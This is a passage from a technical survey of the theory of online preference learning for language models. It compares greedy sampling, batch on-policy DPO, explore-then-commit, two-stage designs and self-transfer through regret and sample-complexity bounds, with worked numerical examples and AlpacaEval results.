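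The theorem assumes that the reward class is compact, contains the true reward function, and consists of functions that are continuous in the response. It also assumes that, for every function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, a function that ranks the wrong response first fits the labels worse than the true reward function does, by at least a fixed amount on average. The probability that maximum likelihood selects such a function falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

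That total can still be enormous. Kang's proof uses the same limit on probability ratios as the other greedy proofs, and its bound contains a factor of exp(8B/beta), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the average under pi_ref. For B = 0.5, the factor is about 3,000 at beta = 0.5 and 7 × 10^86 at beta = 0.02.

This result does not contradict the lower bounds of Ji and colleagues because it assumes a fixed margin, while their hardest problems have gaps that shrink as T grows. The condition is also very restrictive. Suppose two functions in the class rank different responses first, and the weights of one can change continuously into the weights of the other without leaving the class. Somewhere along the way the top two responses must tie, which violates the margin. A linear class with a convex set of weights can therefore meet the condition only if all its functions have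 the same best response, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of reward functions.

Kang ran simulations with linear rewards and six responses at beta = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Regret per round was close to zero well before round 100, and total regret levelled off. Under the true reward function, the top two responses differed by at least 0.27 for all 20,000 prompts, because Kang searched candidate problems for one with a clear margin. The average gap was 1.90, which makes the best response easy to identify. As Kang notes, the fitted class included a function that gives every response the same reward, so the simulation does not meet the theorem's margin condition.

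Under the same conditions, the expected temperature-zero regret also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons when both responses always come from pi_ref. By this measure, a learner can identify the best response quickly without updating the policy that collects its data.

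## Online direct preference optimisation in batches

Greedy sampling refits the rewards after every comparison, but developers usually retrain on large batches, and many use the ordinary DPO loss with no exploration bonus. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that this method converges quickly once the batches are large enough. *The Importance of Online Data* had already used coverage to explain why online training beats offline training. Kim and colleagues also explain how coverage changes as the policy improves.

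### The algorithm

Xie and colleagues analysed a version of online DPO that refits to all the data after each round. In the batch version, the learner collects n prompts and samples two responses to each from the current policy pi_k. It then sets pi_(k+1) to the policy that minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone. The learner starts from pi_0 = pi_ref and keeps pi_ref in the loss throughout.

The theorem covers linear softmax policies, which have the form

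pi_theta(a | x) proportional to pi_ref(a | x) × exp(theta · phi(x, a)).

The feature vector phi is known, with dimension d and length at most 1, and the weight vector theta has length at most W. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy class contains pi*, whose weights theta* are the reward weights divided by beta. Reward gaps in this class can reach R = 2 × beta × W, so for a fixed reward range, W grows like 1/beta.

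### How one batch improves the next

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, at beta = 0.1. Suppose pi_ref gives A once in about 1,100 answers, and A's reward is 0.7 higher than B's. The optimal policy then gives each response half the time. Only pairs that contain both A and B carry information. With batches of 100,000 pairs, the learner progresses as follows:

- In the first batch, about 182 pairs contain both responses. The policy's log-odds of A, which began 7 below the target, now have a standard error of 1.6.
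- If that estimate is one standard error too low, the new policy gives A 17% of the time. About 28,000 pairs in the second batch contain both responses, and the standard error falls to 0.13.
- In the third batch, about half the pairs contain both, and the standard error is 0.095.

Three batches from pi_ref would have given a standard error of 0.91. Further on-policy batches leave the standard error at about 0.095, because the learner fits each batch separately.

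For general features, Kim and colleagues define the coverage of pi* by pi as the smallest C such that, in every direction, the features vary at most C times as much under pi* as under pi. Let C(w) be the worst coverage among policies whose weights are within w of theta*. C(w) equals 1 at w = 0 and is at most exp(2w).

If the weights of pi_k are within w_k of theta*, the proof bounds the next distance in four steps. The DPO fit predicts preferences between responses from pi_k with a mean squared error of about d/n. Inverting the sigmoid turns this into an error in reward gaps, at the cost of a factor of exp(2R). Coverage then transfers the error from pi_k to pi*, which adds the factor C(w_k). Finally, the proof assumes that the features' variance under pi* is at least lambda in every direction, which converts the error into a distance between weights. Up to logarithms, the result is

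w_(k+1)² ≤ c × C(w_k)/n, where c is about exp(2R) × d/(lambda × beta²).

If n is large enough for the first update to halve the distance, C(w_1) is no larger than C(w_0), and the next bound is tighter. Kim and colleagues assume that √C(w) is convex, or replace C(w) with exp(2w), whose square root is convex. The distance then keeps shrinking by at least the same factor until it reaches a floor of about √(c/n).

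The theorem states this for any shrinking factor eta between 0 and 1. If n is at least about c × C(W)/(eta × W)², then with high probability

‖theta_K − theta*‖² ≤ the larger of (a constant × c/n) and W² × eta^(2K).

If we take beta × W to be about 1 and omit factors of d and lambda, the batch-size threshold is C(W). To come within epsilon of theta*, the learner needs about log(W/epsilon) batches, or log(W/epsilon) × C(W) comparisons in total, as long as W²/epsilon² is below C(W). For smaller epsilon, the floor on batch size requires W²/epsilon² comparisons per batch, so the total grows at the usual 1/epsilon² rate, but without the coverage factor.

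### How large the first batch must be

With one prompt and a separate feature for each response, C(W) can reach about exp(1.41 × W)/d. For ten responses (d = 10) and beta × W = 1, C(W) can therefore reach about 140,000 at beta = 0.1 and 1.9 × 10^11 at beta = 0.05. The first batch must be large enough to contain responses that pi_ref rarely gives, as in the two-response problem on which online DPO stalls.

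The factor 1/lambda can be just as large, because responses drawn from a nearly deterministic pi* hardly vary. In the running example with responses A, B and C, lambda is 0.12 at beta = 0.5 but about 3 × 10^-22 at beta = 0.02.

Later batches can be much smaller than the first. The batch size needed to halve the distance is proportional to C(w)/w². If C(w) = exp(2w), this ratio is 4.9 million at w = 10, 881 at w = 5, 7 at w = 1 and 10,200 at w = 0.01. Kim and colleagues show that when coverage grows fast enough with w, batches can shrink geometrically until w is around 1, after which one large batch gives the final accuracy. The total size is then of the same order as the first and last batches together.

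### Learners that sample only from pi_ref

An offline learner also needs about C(W) comparisons to begin learning, but coverage still affects its error after that. Kim and colleagues prove that any method whose n comparisons all come from pi_ref has a worst-case expected distance from theta* of at least about √(d × C(W)/n). Even ignoring the factor d, reaching a distance of epsilon therefore takes at least about C(W)/epsilon² comparisons.

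Suppose W = 10, C(W) = 10^6 and all constants are 1. For epsilon = 0.1, the offline learner needs at least 10^8 comparisons and the on-policy learner needs about 4.6 × 10^6. For epsilon = 0.001, the offline learner needs at least 10^12 and the on-policy learner about 10^9.

Both figures use the distance between weights, so they are comparable. The on-policy theorem also bounds KL divergence in both directions, since each is at most the squared distance between weights. The offline lower bound is for KL(pi* ‖ pi), which can be large just because pi almost never gives a response that pi* gives. A shortfall in J, however, is beta × KL(pi ‖ pi*). The proof builds its hard cases from nearly uniform target policies. These differ enough in total variation for Pinsker's inequality to give a lower bound of the same order on KL(pi ‖ pi*), so the offline disadvantage extends to J.

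### Designing the comparisons in advance

A second algorithm removes C(W) and lambda from the bound and needs only two batches. It draws half of its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the learner computes before training.

For each prompt, the learner finds the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response, a standard problem in experimental design. It then solves a similar problem over all prompts and responses together and keeps the resulting distribution over prompts. In the example with A and B, the design gives each response a probability of one half. More than a third of the pairs in the first batch would contain both A and B, compared with one in 550 under pi_ref.

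The designed samples make the first fit accurate enough that no response is much less likely under pi_1 than under pi*. The second batch, half of which is drawn from pi_1, therefore covers pi* well. With beta × W about 1 and epsilon at most about 1/d, each batch needs about d × W²/epsilon² comparisons, where epsilon measures error relative to how much the features vary under pi*. A small error in this sense is a weaker guarantee than closeness in every weight, but it is enough to bound the shortfall in J.

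The design requires known features and, for every prompt, a calculation over all possible responses, which is impossible for long text. The learner must also be free to choose prompts and show people responses that pi_ref would almost never write. A looser form of the idea may still be useful. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, 2026) proposes that training benefits from diverse data at first and high-quality data later, and reports experiments with five language models.

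### Regret, including the first batch

The KL bound above limits the loss per round in batch k to at most beta × w_k². In the example with A and B, if each estimate is one standard error off, the first batch adds about 6,900 to regret, the second 2,300 and the third 20. Every later batch adds about 11, so with a fixed batch size regret keeps growing in proportion to T, though slowly.

Doubling the batch size each time solves this. Let the first batch have n_0 comparisons, enough to halve the distance. While the distance keeps halving, the loss per round falls by a factor of four and the number of rounds doubles, so these batches together add at most 2 × n_0 × beta × W². After that, each batch adds roughly the same amount, and the number of batches grows like log T. With beta × W about 1, the recursion gives regret of at most about

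(d/(lambda × beta)) × (C(W) × log n_0 + log² T).

This bound grows as slowly in T as the bounds for greedy sampling. The coverage term is incurred only once, but at small beta it can exceed all the regret that follows. The guarantee also requires choosing n_0 correctly, and the right size depends on C(W) and lambda, which the learner doesn't know.

### Learning from reward scores

In reward distillation, a reward model scores responses, and the learner fits the policy's implicit reward differences to the differences in score. These scores have no label noise. Kim and colleagues prove, for general function classes, that the error of on-policy distillation falls as 1/n until it reaches the reward model's own error. The corresponding rate for DPO is 1/√n, because its theorem bounds the squared error. The proof for distillation assumes that the policy class can reproduce the scores exactly and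 that coverage, defined using average absolute deviations, improves steadily near the target.

REBEL, an existing distillation method, measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of pi_ref. If every update is exact, the policy after K updates is proportional to pi_ref × exp(K × r/beta), which approaches a policy that always gives the best response as K grows. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, five updates reduce J to 0.468, below pi_ref's 0.5. Kim and colleagues fix this either by keeping pi_ref in the loss or by subtracting the current policy's implicit reward from the scores.

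Moving the reference helps when the objective is plain expected reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that an on-policy version of REBEL reaches near-optimal reward with a number of samples polynomial in the number of draws the starting model needs to find an optimal response. They also show that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, can make the best response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even with a KL penalty towards the starting model.

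A fixed reference does not guarantee convergence if preferences violate Bradley-Terry. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that maximises win rate minus a KL penalty. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and pi_ref is uniform. With fully on-policy sampling, the updates oscillate if beta is below about 0.115. If the reference follows the current policy, the updates oscillate at every beta. The paper reports similar behaviour for DPO.

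### Results on language models

Kim and colleagues first trained a Pythia-1.4B model to summarise posts, using a larger Pythia reward model to label the data. Over five runs, on-policy DPO improved in win rate and reward score across five iterations. Offline DPO, trained for five epochs on the first batch, levelled off early and in places got worse after the first epoch.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, using UltraFeedback prompts and the ArmoRM reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 31.97. The offline scores were measured after three epochs for the first two methods and after five for REBEL.

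| Method | Offline | Iteration 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
| Distillation from soft preference labels, fixed pi_ref | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.85 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| REBEL with adjusted scores | – | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

On-policy DPO finished 4.2 points above offline DPO, although offline DPO scored higher on some academic benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA (57.16 against 55.54). REBEL's score fell after its third iteration, as the theory predicts, but only by 0.9 points, and the chat results don't show how much scores vary across runs. Neither new distillation method beat on-policy DPO, despite their faster theoretical rate.

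Further iterations of DPO do not always improve the model. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7 against GPT-4.1-nano at the second iteration but fell to 23.4 at the third. Using an average of earlier models as the reference gave 31.6 at the third iteration, and learning the weights of that average gave 38.8.

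## Exploring first and committing afterwards

An explore-then-commit learner replaces its policy only once, after n rounds of exploration, whereas the greedy and batch learners keep replacing theirs throughout the run.

Suppose each exploratory round costs at most 1, and the new policy then falls short by c/n per round, the rate that the KL term makes possible. Total regret is at most about

n + c × T/n.

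The two terms balance at n = √(c × T), where the total regret is 2 × √(c × T). If the shortfall shrinks only as c/√n, as it does without the KL term, the lowest total is about 1.9 × (c × T)^(2/3). With a million rounds and c = 1, the learner should explore for 1,000 rounds in the first case, for a regret of about 2,000, and for 6,300 rounds in the second, for a regret of about 19,000. A learner that refits every round and falls short by c/t in round t has a regret of only about 14, provided its own responses keep covering those of pi*.

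Reducing the regret per exploratory round lowers the total regret but not its growth rate. In the three-response example, pi_ref incurs a regret of 0.154 per round, so the learner can explore for about 2,500 rounds, and the total regret falls to about 785.

The √T arises because the learner ignores all feedback on the policy it has committed to. Suppose it instead works in k batches and computes each batch's policy from the batch before. If each batch is T^(1/k) times as long as the last, the total is k × T^(1/k):

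| Batches, including the exploratory one | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 300 |
| 4 | 126 |
| 10 | 40 |

One extra update removes 85% of the regret, so developers who can retrain a few times have little reason to commit after the first stage, unless the later data are much less useful than the exploratory data.

The learner also needs to know T to choose n. If it explores for 1,000 rounds and the run lasts 100 million, its regret is about 101,000, whereas the right n would have given 20,000. The usual remedy is to plan for a short run and restart with double the planned length each time it runs out, which multiplies the regret by at most about three.

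### Two-stage mixed sampling

The first proof that KL regularisation reduces the number of samples from order 1/epsilon² to 1/epsilon used a two-stage design. It comes from Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their learner does the following:

1. Draw m responses from pi_ref and collect feedback on them.
2. Fit a reward function and compute its optimal policy, the intermediate policy.
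3. Draw n responses from the intermediate policy and collect feedback.
4. Refit to all m + n observations and output the policy that is optimal for the new estimate.

When the learner observes rewards directly and their range is a constant, the output policy comes within about epsilon of J(pi*) if m is of order (D²/beta²) × log N and n is of order log N/(beta × epsilon). The total is therefore of order

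max(D²/beta², 1/(beta × epsilon)) × log N.

Here N is the covering number of the reward class, and D measures how well pi_ref covers every response. D² is the largest value, over all responses a and all pairs of reward functions R1 and R2 in the class, of

(R1(a) − R2(a))² / (the average of (R1 − R2)² over prompts and responses from pi_ref).

For a single prompt whose responses can have any rewards, D² is 1 divided by the probability of pi_ref's rarest response. It is 3 in the three-response example and 10,000 if pi_ref gives its rarest response once in 10,000 times. For rewards linear in d features, a well-designed sampling policy can reduce D² to about d.

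The two requirements combine as a maximum, not a product, because the first stage only needs to produce a rough estimate. After m samples, the average squared error under pi_ref is about (log N)/m, so the squared error on any single response is at most about D² × (log N)/m. The first stage uses enough samples to bring every error below beta. The optimal policy depends on rewards only through exp(r/beta), so if two estimates are both within beta of the truth, the probabilities their optimal policies assign to any response differ by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55.

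The intermediate policy therefore covers pi*, the output policy and everything between them, however badly pi_ref covered them. The shortfall of the output policy is then at most a constant times its squared error under the intermediate policy, divided by beta. This bound is of order log N/(beta × n) and does not include D. The two-batch DPO design described earlier works in the same way, but uses designed samples instead of samples from pi_ref.

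Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For beta below 1/4 and epsilon below 1/256, any algorithm needs at least about

min(1/(beta × epsilon), 1/epsilon²) × log N

samples on some problem. Once epsilon is below beta, this matches the second-stage requirement, so no algorithm can improve on that term in general. The lower bound does not settle whether the first-stage term D²/beta² is necessary.

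Both results extend to comparisons under Bradley-Terry, but the upper bound on each stage then grows by a factor of exp(R).

### What the second stage saves

If the learner stops after the first stage, the corresponding bound is D² × log N/(beta × epsilon). The second stage divides this bound by the smaller of D² and beta/epsilon. For epsilon = 0.01, the reduction is at most a factor of 50 at beta = 0.5 and at most a factor of 2 at beta = 0.02. The reduction reaches the full factor of D² only when epsilon is below beta/D².

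Later work showed that a learner with data only from pi_ref can do better than this bound, though not as well as two stages at high accuracy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an uncertainty bonus from each estimated reward. With high probability, every remaining error is then an underestimate, and the average squared error is largest under pi* instead of the learner's policy. This mirrors the argument for optimism, so pi_ref only has to cover pi*. In the bound, the average of D² over responses from pi* replaces its worst case.

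The difference can be large. Suppose pi_ref splits its responses almost evenly between A and B and gives C, the worst response, once in 10,000 times. At beta = 0.5, the worst-case D² is 10,000, but the average under pi* is 2.2. For epsilon = 0.01, the pessimistic learner needs about 440 × log N samples, while the bound for two-stage sampling is 40,000 × log N because its first stage requires an accurate estimate for C. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that an offline learner can also reach the 1/epsilon rate without the uncertainty bonus, and it too needs coverage of pi* alone.

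The comparison reverses when good responses are rare. The same offline analysis proves that any method limited to pi_ref's data needs at least about C × log N/(beta × epsilon) samples in the worst case, where the coverage C is the largest ratio of pi*'s probability to pi_ref's. The second stage avoids multiplying the accuracy term, log N/(beta × epsilon), by C because it samples from a policy that already gives good responses often.

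Zhao and colleagues convert their regret bound for KL-UCB, which needs no coverage condition, into a sample complexity of about d × log N/(beta × epsilon), where d is the eluder dimension. But when pi_ref has good coverage, the two-stage design has the smaller bound. For example, with ten linear features, D² = 10, beta = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.01, the two-stage bound is 200 samples and the KL-UCB bound is about 2,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

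### From sample complexity to regret

Zhao and colleagues bound the number of samples, not the regret, but the schedule's regret can be worked out from their argument. With log N and all constants set to 1, the first stage takes D²/beta² rounds, each with pi_ref's loss. The second stage lasts n rounds, and each loses at most beta/2 because every reward error is at most beta. The output policy then loses 1/(beta × n) per round for the rest of the T-round run. The total of these last two losses is smallest when n is √(2 × T)/beta, where it equals √(2 × T), or about 1,400 over a million rounds.

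Now suppose the learner keeps the first stage but refits after every later round instead of committing. All its later policies stay within the factor of e⁴ of each other, so its shortfall t rounds into the second stage is about 1/(beta × t). Its regret would be at most about

D²/beta² + (1/beta) × log T.

In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, that is 12 + 28 = 40. Exploring first is thus compatible with logarithmic regret, and the √T comes from committing afterwards.

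An initial stage could even help greedy sampling, whose bound contains exp(2/beta) because its early estimates may be badly wrong. Once every error is below beta, the constant e⁴ replaces that factor. Reaching this accuracy takes D²/beta² exploratory rounds, which is worthwhile only if pi_ref covers every response reasonably well. In the two-response problem on which online DPO stalls, D² is itself exp(1/(8 × beta)), so exploring with pi_ref would not help.

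### Preferences that form cycles

A direct comparison of greedy sampling with explore-then-commit comes from Lee and colleagues, who drop the assumption of a hidden reward. In their model, each response has a list of d known features phi(a), and

P(a1 preferred to a2) = sigma(phi(a1)ᵀ Theta phi(a2)).

The unknown d × d matrix Theta is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. A response compared with itself therefore wins with probability 1/2.

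This model can represent intransitive preferences, which run in a cycle. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle and the score is 0.98 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, the preferences form the same 70% cycle as in the earlier example of identity preference optimisation. The matrix Theta has rank 2 in this example, and also in Bradley-Terry with linear rewards if one of the features is constant. In general, Theta has rank 2r, and a larger r allows more independent patterns of preference.

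Low rank greatly reduces the number of parameters the learner has to estimate. With 100 features, a general skew-symmetric matrix has 4,950 free parameters, while one of rank 2 has only 197.

The learner plays the equilibrium policy for its estimate of Theta. As with rewards, its shortfall, here measured from one half against the worst opponent, is about the square of the estimation error divided by beta. The proof has three steps:

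- Under the estimate, the learner's policy scores at least one half against every opponent. Its true shortfall is therefore at most the error in the predicted result against the worst opponent.
- If that opponent played the learner's own policy, the error would be zero, because both the estimate and the truth give exactly one half. The error is therefore at most proportional to the distance between the two policies times the error in Theta.
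- The penalty makes it costly for the opponent to move away. The squared distance between the policies is at most a constant times the shortfall divided by beta.

These steps give X ≤ e × √(X/beta) + e², up to constants, where X is the shortfall and e is the error in Theta. When beta is not large, X is therefore at most of order e²/beta. The argument assumes only that the penalty is strongly convex and does not use the closed form of the KL-regularised policy, so it also applies to penalties such as Tsallis entropy.

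### The two schedules on the same problem

Both algorithms require an exploration policy rho whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. C_min measures this variation as the average squared component of the feature vectors in the direction where that average is smallest. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, C_min cannot exceed 1/d. The table omits constants, logarithms of d and factors for the slope of the sigmoid.

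| | Greedy sampling | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|
| First response | current equilibrium policy | rho for n rounds, then one fixed equilibrium policy |
| Second response | rho in every round | same policy as the first |
| Estimate of Theta | maximum likelihood | maximum likelihood with a penalty that favours low rank |
| Regret bound | d⁴ × log² T/(beta × C_min) | √(r × T/beta)/C_min² |
| Bound that does not depend on beta | d² × √T × log T/√C_min | (r × T²/C_min⁴)^(1/3) |

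Neither bound contains a factor exponential in 1/beta. Lee and colleagues calculate that the earlier theorem for greedy sampling under general preferences would give a factor of exp(9/beta) on this problem, though it does not require rho.

Lee and colleagues omit C_min in their conference abstract, which leaves regret bounds of d⁴ × log² T/beta for greedy sampling and √(r × T/beta) for explore-then-commit. With d = 10 and r = beta = 1, the two bounds cross near T = 10^14. For smaller T, the explore-then-commit bound is lower, even though it grows faster with T.

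Two-stage designs compare less favourably under the full bounds, because explore-then-commit depends more heavily on C_min. At the best possible value, C_min = 1/10, its bound is 100 × √T and the crossing moves to about 5 × 10^11. At C_min = 1/100, the crossing is at about 2 × 10^9. A value of 1/100 is realistic if the learner has to find rho itself, because the procedure Lee and colleagues suggest may return a policy whose variation is lower than the best by a factor of d. That procedure also takes about d²/C_min² rounds.

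The full explore-then-commit bound grows at least like d², because 1/C_min is at least d, although the abstract also calls it free of polynomial factors in d. With 4,000 features, the bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10^14 rounds. The low-rank estimator needs an initial d × r/C_min⁴ or so exploratory comparisons. For d = 10 and the best C_min, that is 100,000 comparisons, which requires a run of at least a million rounds with the recommended n.

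### Why two stages have the smaller bound in high dimension

Explore-then-commit benefits from collecting every exploratory comparison with the same fixed policy, because standard results on low-rank estimation then apply and the error depends on the rank r. Greedy sampling chooses its policies based on earlier labels, and its analysis does not use the low rank and treats Theta as d² unknown numbers.

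A proof based on the eluder dimension would not fix this. Lee and colleagues show that the eluder dimension grows like d² even when the rank is 2, because the class contains matrices that affect only one pair of features, and an adversary can choose comparisons that reveal these pairs one at a time. The logarithm of the covering number grows only like d × r.

That difference suggests that greedy sampling can exploit low rank too. The greedy bounds of Wang and colleagues, which also cover general preferences, contain the logarithm of the covering number but no eluder dimension. For this class, they should grow like d × r times a power of log T, although with a factor exponential in 1/beta. Wang and colleagues caution that the two sets of guarantees are not directly comparable because the models, penalties and coverage assumptions differ. At moderate beta, the advantage of two stages may therefore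 come more from the available proofs than from the schedules.

Whether regret counts the second response matters at least as much. Greedy sampling draws that response from rho in every round and leaves it out of the regret. Counting both responses would make the total grow in proportion to T, as with pi_ref in XPO. The explore-then-commit learner uses its equilibrium policy for both responses once it has committed, so its regret still grows like √T even when both count. Explore-then-commit therefore has the better long-run guarantee for users who see both answers.

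Lee and colleagues simulated only greedy sampling, so their experiments don't compare it with explore-then-commit. They used 5 or 10 features, 10,000 rounds and 20 random seeds. Regret grew like log T at beta = 100 and like √T at beta = 0.001, as the bounds predict.

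## Deploying a policy trained offline on the learner's own data

In the self-transfer approach of Huang and colleagues, an online algorithm such as XPO runs for a while, an offline method computes a new policy from all the data collected, and the learner deploys that policy in place of the online one. The data come from a learner that improves as it collects them, whereas an explore-then-commit learner computes its final policy from data gathered by a fixed exploration policy. Self-transfer needs no outside reward model. It relies on the claims that a low-regret learner collects data that are informative about pi*, and that an offline method can learn more from those data than the online learner does.

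### Policies with high value cover the best policy

The first claim rests on a lemma about the coverage coefficient of pi* by pi, which is the average of pi*(a)/pi(a) over responses a drawn from pi*. Huang and colleagues prove that

coverage of pi* by pi ≤ 1 + G × (J(pi*) − J(pi))/beta,

where G = g(exp(2R/beta)) and g(x) = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x). They write kappa for g, but here kappa already stands for the flatness of the sigmoid. G is always a little larger than exp(2R/beta).

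The lemma applies to policies that assign every response a probability between exp(−R/beta) and exp(R/beta) times its probability under pi_ref. The optimal policy for any reward function with range R meets this condition, so the learner can discard policies that violate it before collecting any data.

To see why the lemma holds, take one prompt and let u(a) = pi*(a)/pi(a). The average of u over responses from pi is 1, so

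- the coverage coefficient minus 1 equals the average of (u − 1)² under pi;
- the value gap divided by beta, which is KL(pi ‖ pi*), equals the average of u − 1 − log u under pi.

The ratio of these two expressions is g(u) = (u − 1)²/(u − 1 − log u), which increases with u. Both policies are within a factor of exp(R/beta) of pi_ref, so u is at most exp(2R/beta) and the ratio is at most G for every response. Averaging over responses and then over prompts gives the lemma. Huang and colleagues reach the same constant by chaining two known inequalities between divergences.

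In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, G is 57.9. The table compares the lemma's bound with the true coverage for four policies. The last column gives a second bound, from the paper's appendix, that uses the errors in the rewards for which a policy is optimal.

| Policy | Value gap | True coverage of pi* | Lemma | Bound from reward errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi_ref | 0.154 | 1.53 | 18.9 | 3.5 |
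| Optimal if A's reward were 0.5 | 0.062 | 1.24 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Optimal if A's reward were 0.75 | 0.015 | 1.06 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| pi* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lemma is loose here because it allows a probability ratio as high as exp(2R/beta) = 54.6, while pi* gives no response more than twice its probability under pi_ref. Using the actual largest ratio instead would make the bound for pi_ref 2.0.

The lemma depends on the limits on the policy class. The policy "Always A" has a value gap of 0.204, not much worse than pi_ref's, but its coverage of pi* is infinite because it never gives B or C. The lemma does not apply to this policy because every policy in the class must give B and C at least 4.5% of the time each.

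### Why the lemma needs the KL term

Without the KL term (beta = 0), a policy can be almost optimal and still generate useless data. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit in which one response has reward R and the others have R − 2 × epsilon. Suppose A has reward 1 and B has reward 0.99. The best policy always gives A. A learner that always gives B loses only 0.01 per round, but its data never contain A, so the coverage coefficient is infinite. Shrinking the reward gap reduces the loss, but the coefficient stays infinite.

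At beta = 0.5 with a uniform pi_ref, the best policy gives A and B about equally often. "Always B" now loses 0.35 per round, nearly all of it from the KL penalty, so a learner with a small value gap must give both responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that regularisation reconciles exploration with exploitation, because the policy with the highest value is also good for collecting data.

That conclusion weakens quickly as beta shrinks. Suppose beta is 0.1, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and pi_ref gives A once in about 8,100 answers. The optimal policy gives A 73% of the time. A learner that has the two rewards backwards gives A once in 180 million answers but loses only 0.13 per round. Its coverage coefficient for pi* is about 95 million, and the lemma's bound is 640 million. Because the coefficient can be this large, better algebra could not remove the exponential factor in G from a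 lemma of this form.

### Training cautiously on the data

For the offline step, Huang and colleagues use RPO, a method from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). RPO looks for a policy whose lead over pi_ref holds up under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. It chooses the policy pi that maximises

(the smallest value, over reward functions r, of [average r under pi − average r under pi_ref + gamma × L(r)]) − beta × KL(pi ‖ pi_ref).

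L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under r, so a reward function that contradicts the labels has a high L(r) and is less likely to be the minimiser. The weight gamma grows as √n, where n is the number of comparisons. Jia's PbPO takes the worst case over a confidence set that either includes or excludes each reward function, whereas RPO penalises reward functions more heavily the worse they fit.

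Suppose that in the three-response example the data contain unlimited comparisons of B with C but none with A. The least favourable reward function assigns A a low reward if the policy gives A more often than pi_ref does, and a high reward if the policy gives it less often, because pi_ref then benefits more than the policy does. RPO's best choice at beta = 0.5 is to leave A at 33%, raise B to 49% and lower C to 18%. An optimistic learner would try A more often, but RPO does not explore, so self-transfer needs an online algorithm to gather the data first.

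The error bound compares RPO's policy, here called pi_off, with pi*. Let h be the average squared error of the predicted preferences on the learner's own comparisons. The shortfall of pi_off is at most the error in the predicted lead of pi* over pi_ref, minus gamma × h, plus a term for label noise. If the data cover pi* well, the error in the lead is small whenever h is. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

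exp(2R) × √(Cov × h) − gamma × h + gamma × log(|Pi|/delta)/n,

where Cov is the coverage of pi* by the average of all the policies that gathered data, and |Pi| is the size of the policy class. The worst h balances the first two terms. With gamma of order exp(2R) × √(n/log(|Pi|/delta)), the result is

J(pi*) − J(pi_off) ≤ a constant × exp(2R) × Cov × √(log(|Pi|/delta)/n).

The learner can set gamma without knowing the coverage, but the bound then contains Cov. Tuning gamma to the true coverage would give √Cov instead.

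### How the complexity term fades

The lemma now bounds Cov. Because J is concave, the average of T policies has a value gap of at most Regret(T)/T. Substituting this into the lemma and the lemma into RPO's error bound gives the main theorem of Huang and colleagues on self-transfer:

J(pi*) − J(pi_off) ≤ a constant × exp(2R) × (1 + G × Regret(T)/(beta × T)) × √(log(|Pi|/delta)/T).

Suppose the online learner's regret is about √(C × T), where C measures the complexity of the policy class (for XPO, the coverability). The factor in the middle is then 1 + (G/beta) × √(C/T), which tends to 1 as T grows. Once it is close to 1, the bound barely depends on C. The online learner's average shortfall is still about √(C/T), so by these bounds the offline policy's shortfall is eventually smaller by a factor of √C.

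The earlier example, a search for one good response among 1,000, has a coverability of 7.3 at beta = 0.5. With all constants set to 1, the middle factor in this example is 4.1 after 10,000 rounds, 2.0 after 100,000 and 1.3 after a million.

The offline policy has a better bound only because the online theorem has to account for the whole search. XPO's bound includes C because, in some rounds, its policies still produce responses that are new to it. RPO's bound applies to the finished dataset, where all that matters is how well the data cover one policy, pi*.

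### When to switch

In the first version of the preprint, Huang and colleagues turn the theorem into an explicit schedule for learning without source reward models. The learner runs an online algorithm until round T0, of order

T0 = G² × C/beta²,

and from then on deploys the policy that RPO computes from its data. Total regret is of order exp(2R) × √T. T0 is the round at which the complexity term in the middle factor falls to 1.

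The table gives T0 for R = 1, ignoring logarithms. Coverability is at most exp(R/beta), because pi_ref gives every response at least exp(−R/beta) times the probability that any policy in the class gives it. The last column is the square root of this bound, which is the largest factor by which self-transfer can improve on XPO.

| beta | G | T0 | Largest possible C | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
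| 1 | 9.3 | 86 × C | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 13,400 × C | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^19 × C | 22,000 | 148 |

The wait is far longer than any training run unless there is little complexity to remove.

The true wait is even longer because XPO's regret bound contains a factor of exp(2R). T0 depends on the square of this factor, so the proof multiplies T0 by exp(4R). For R = 1, this raises T0 about 55-fold, from 86 × C to about 4,700 × C at beta = 1.

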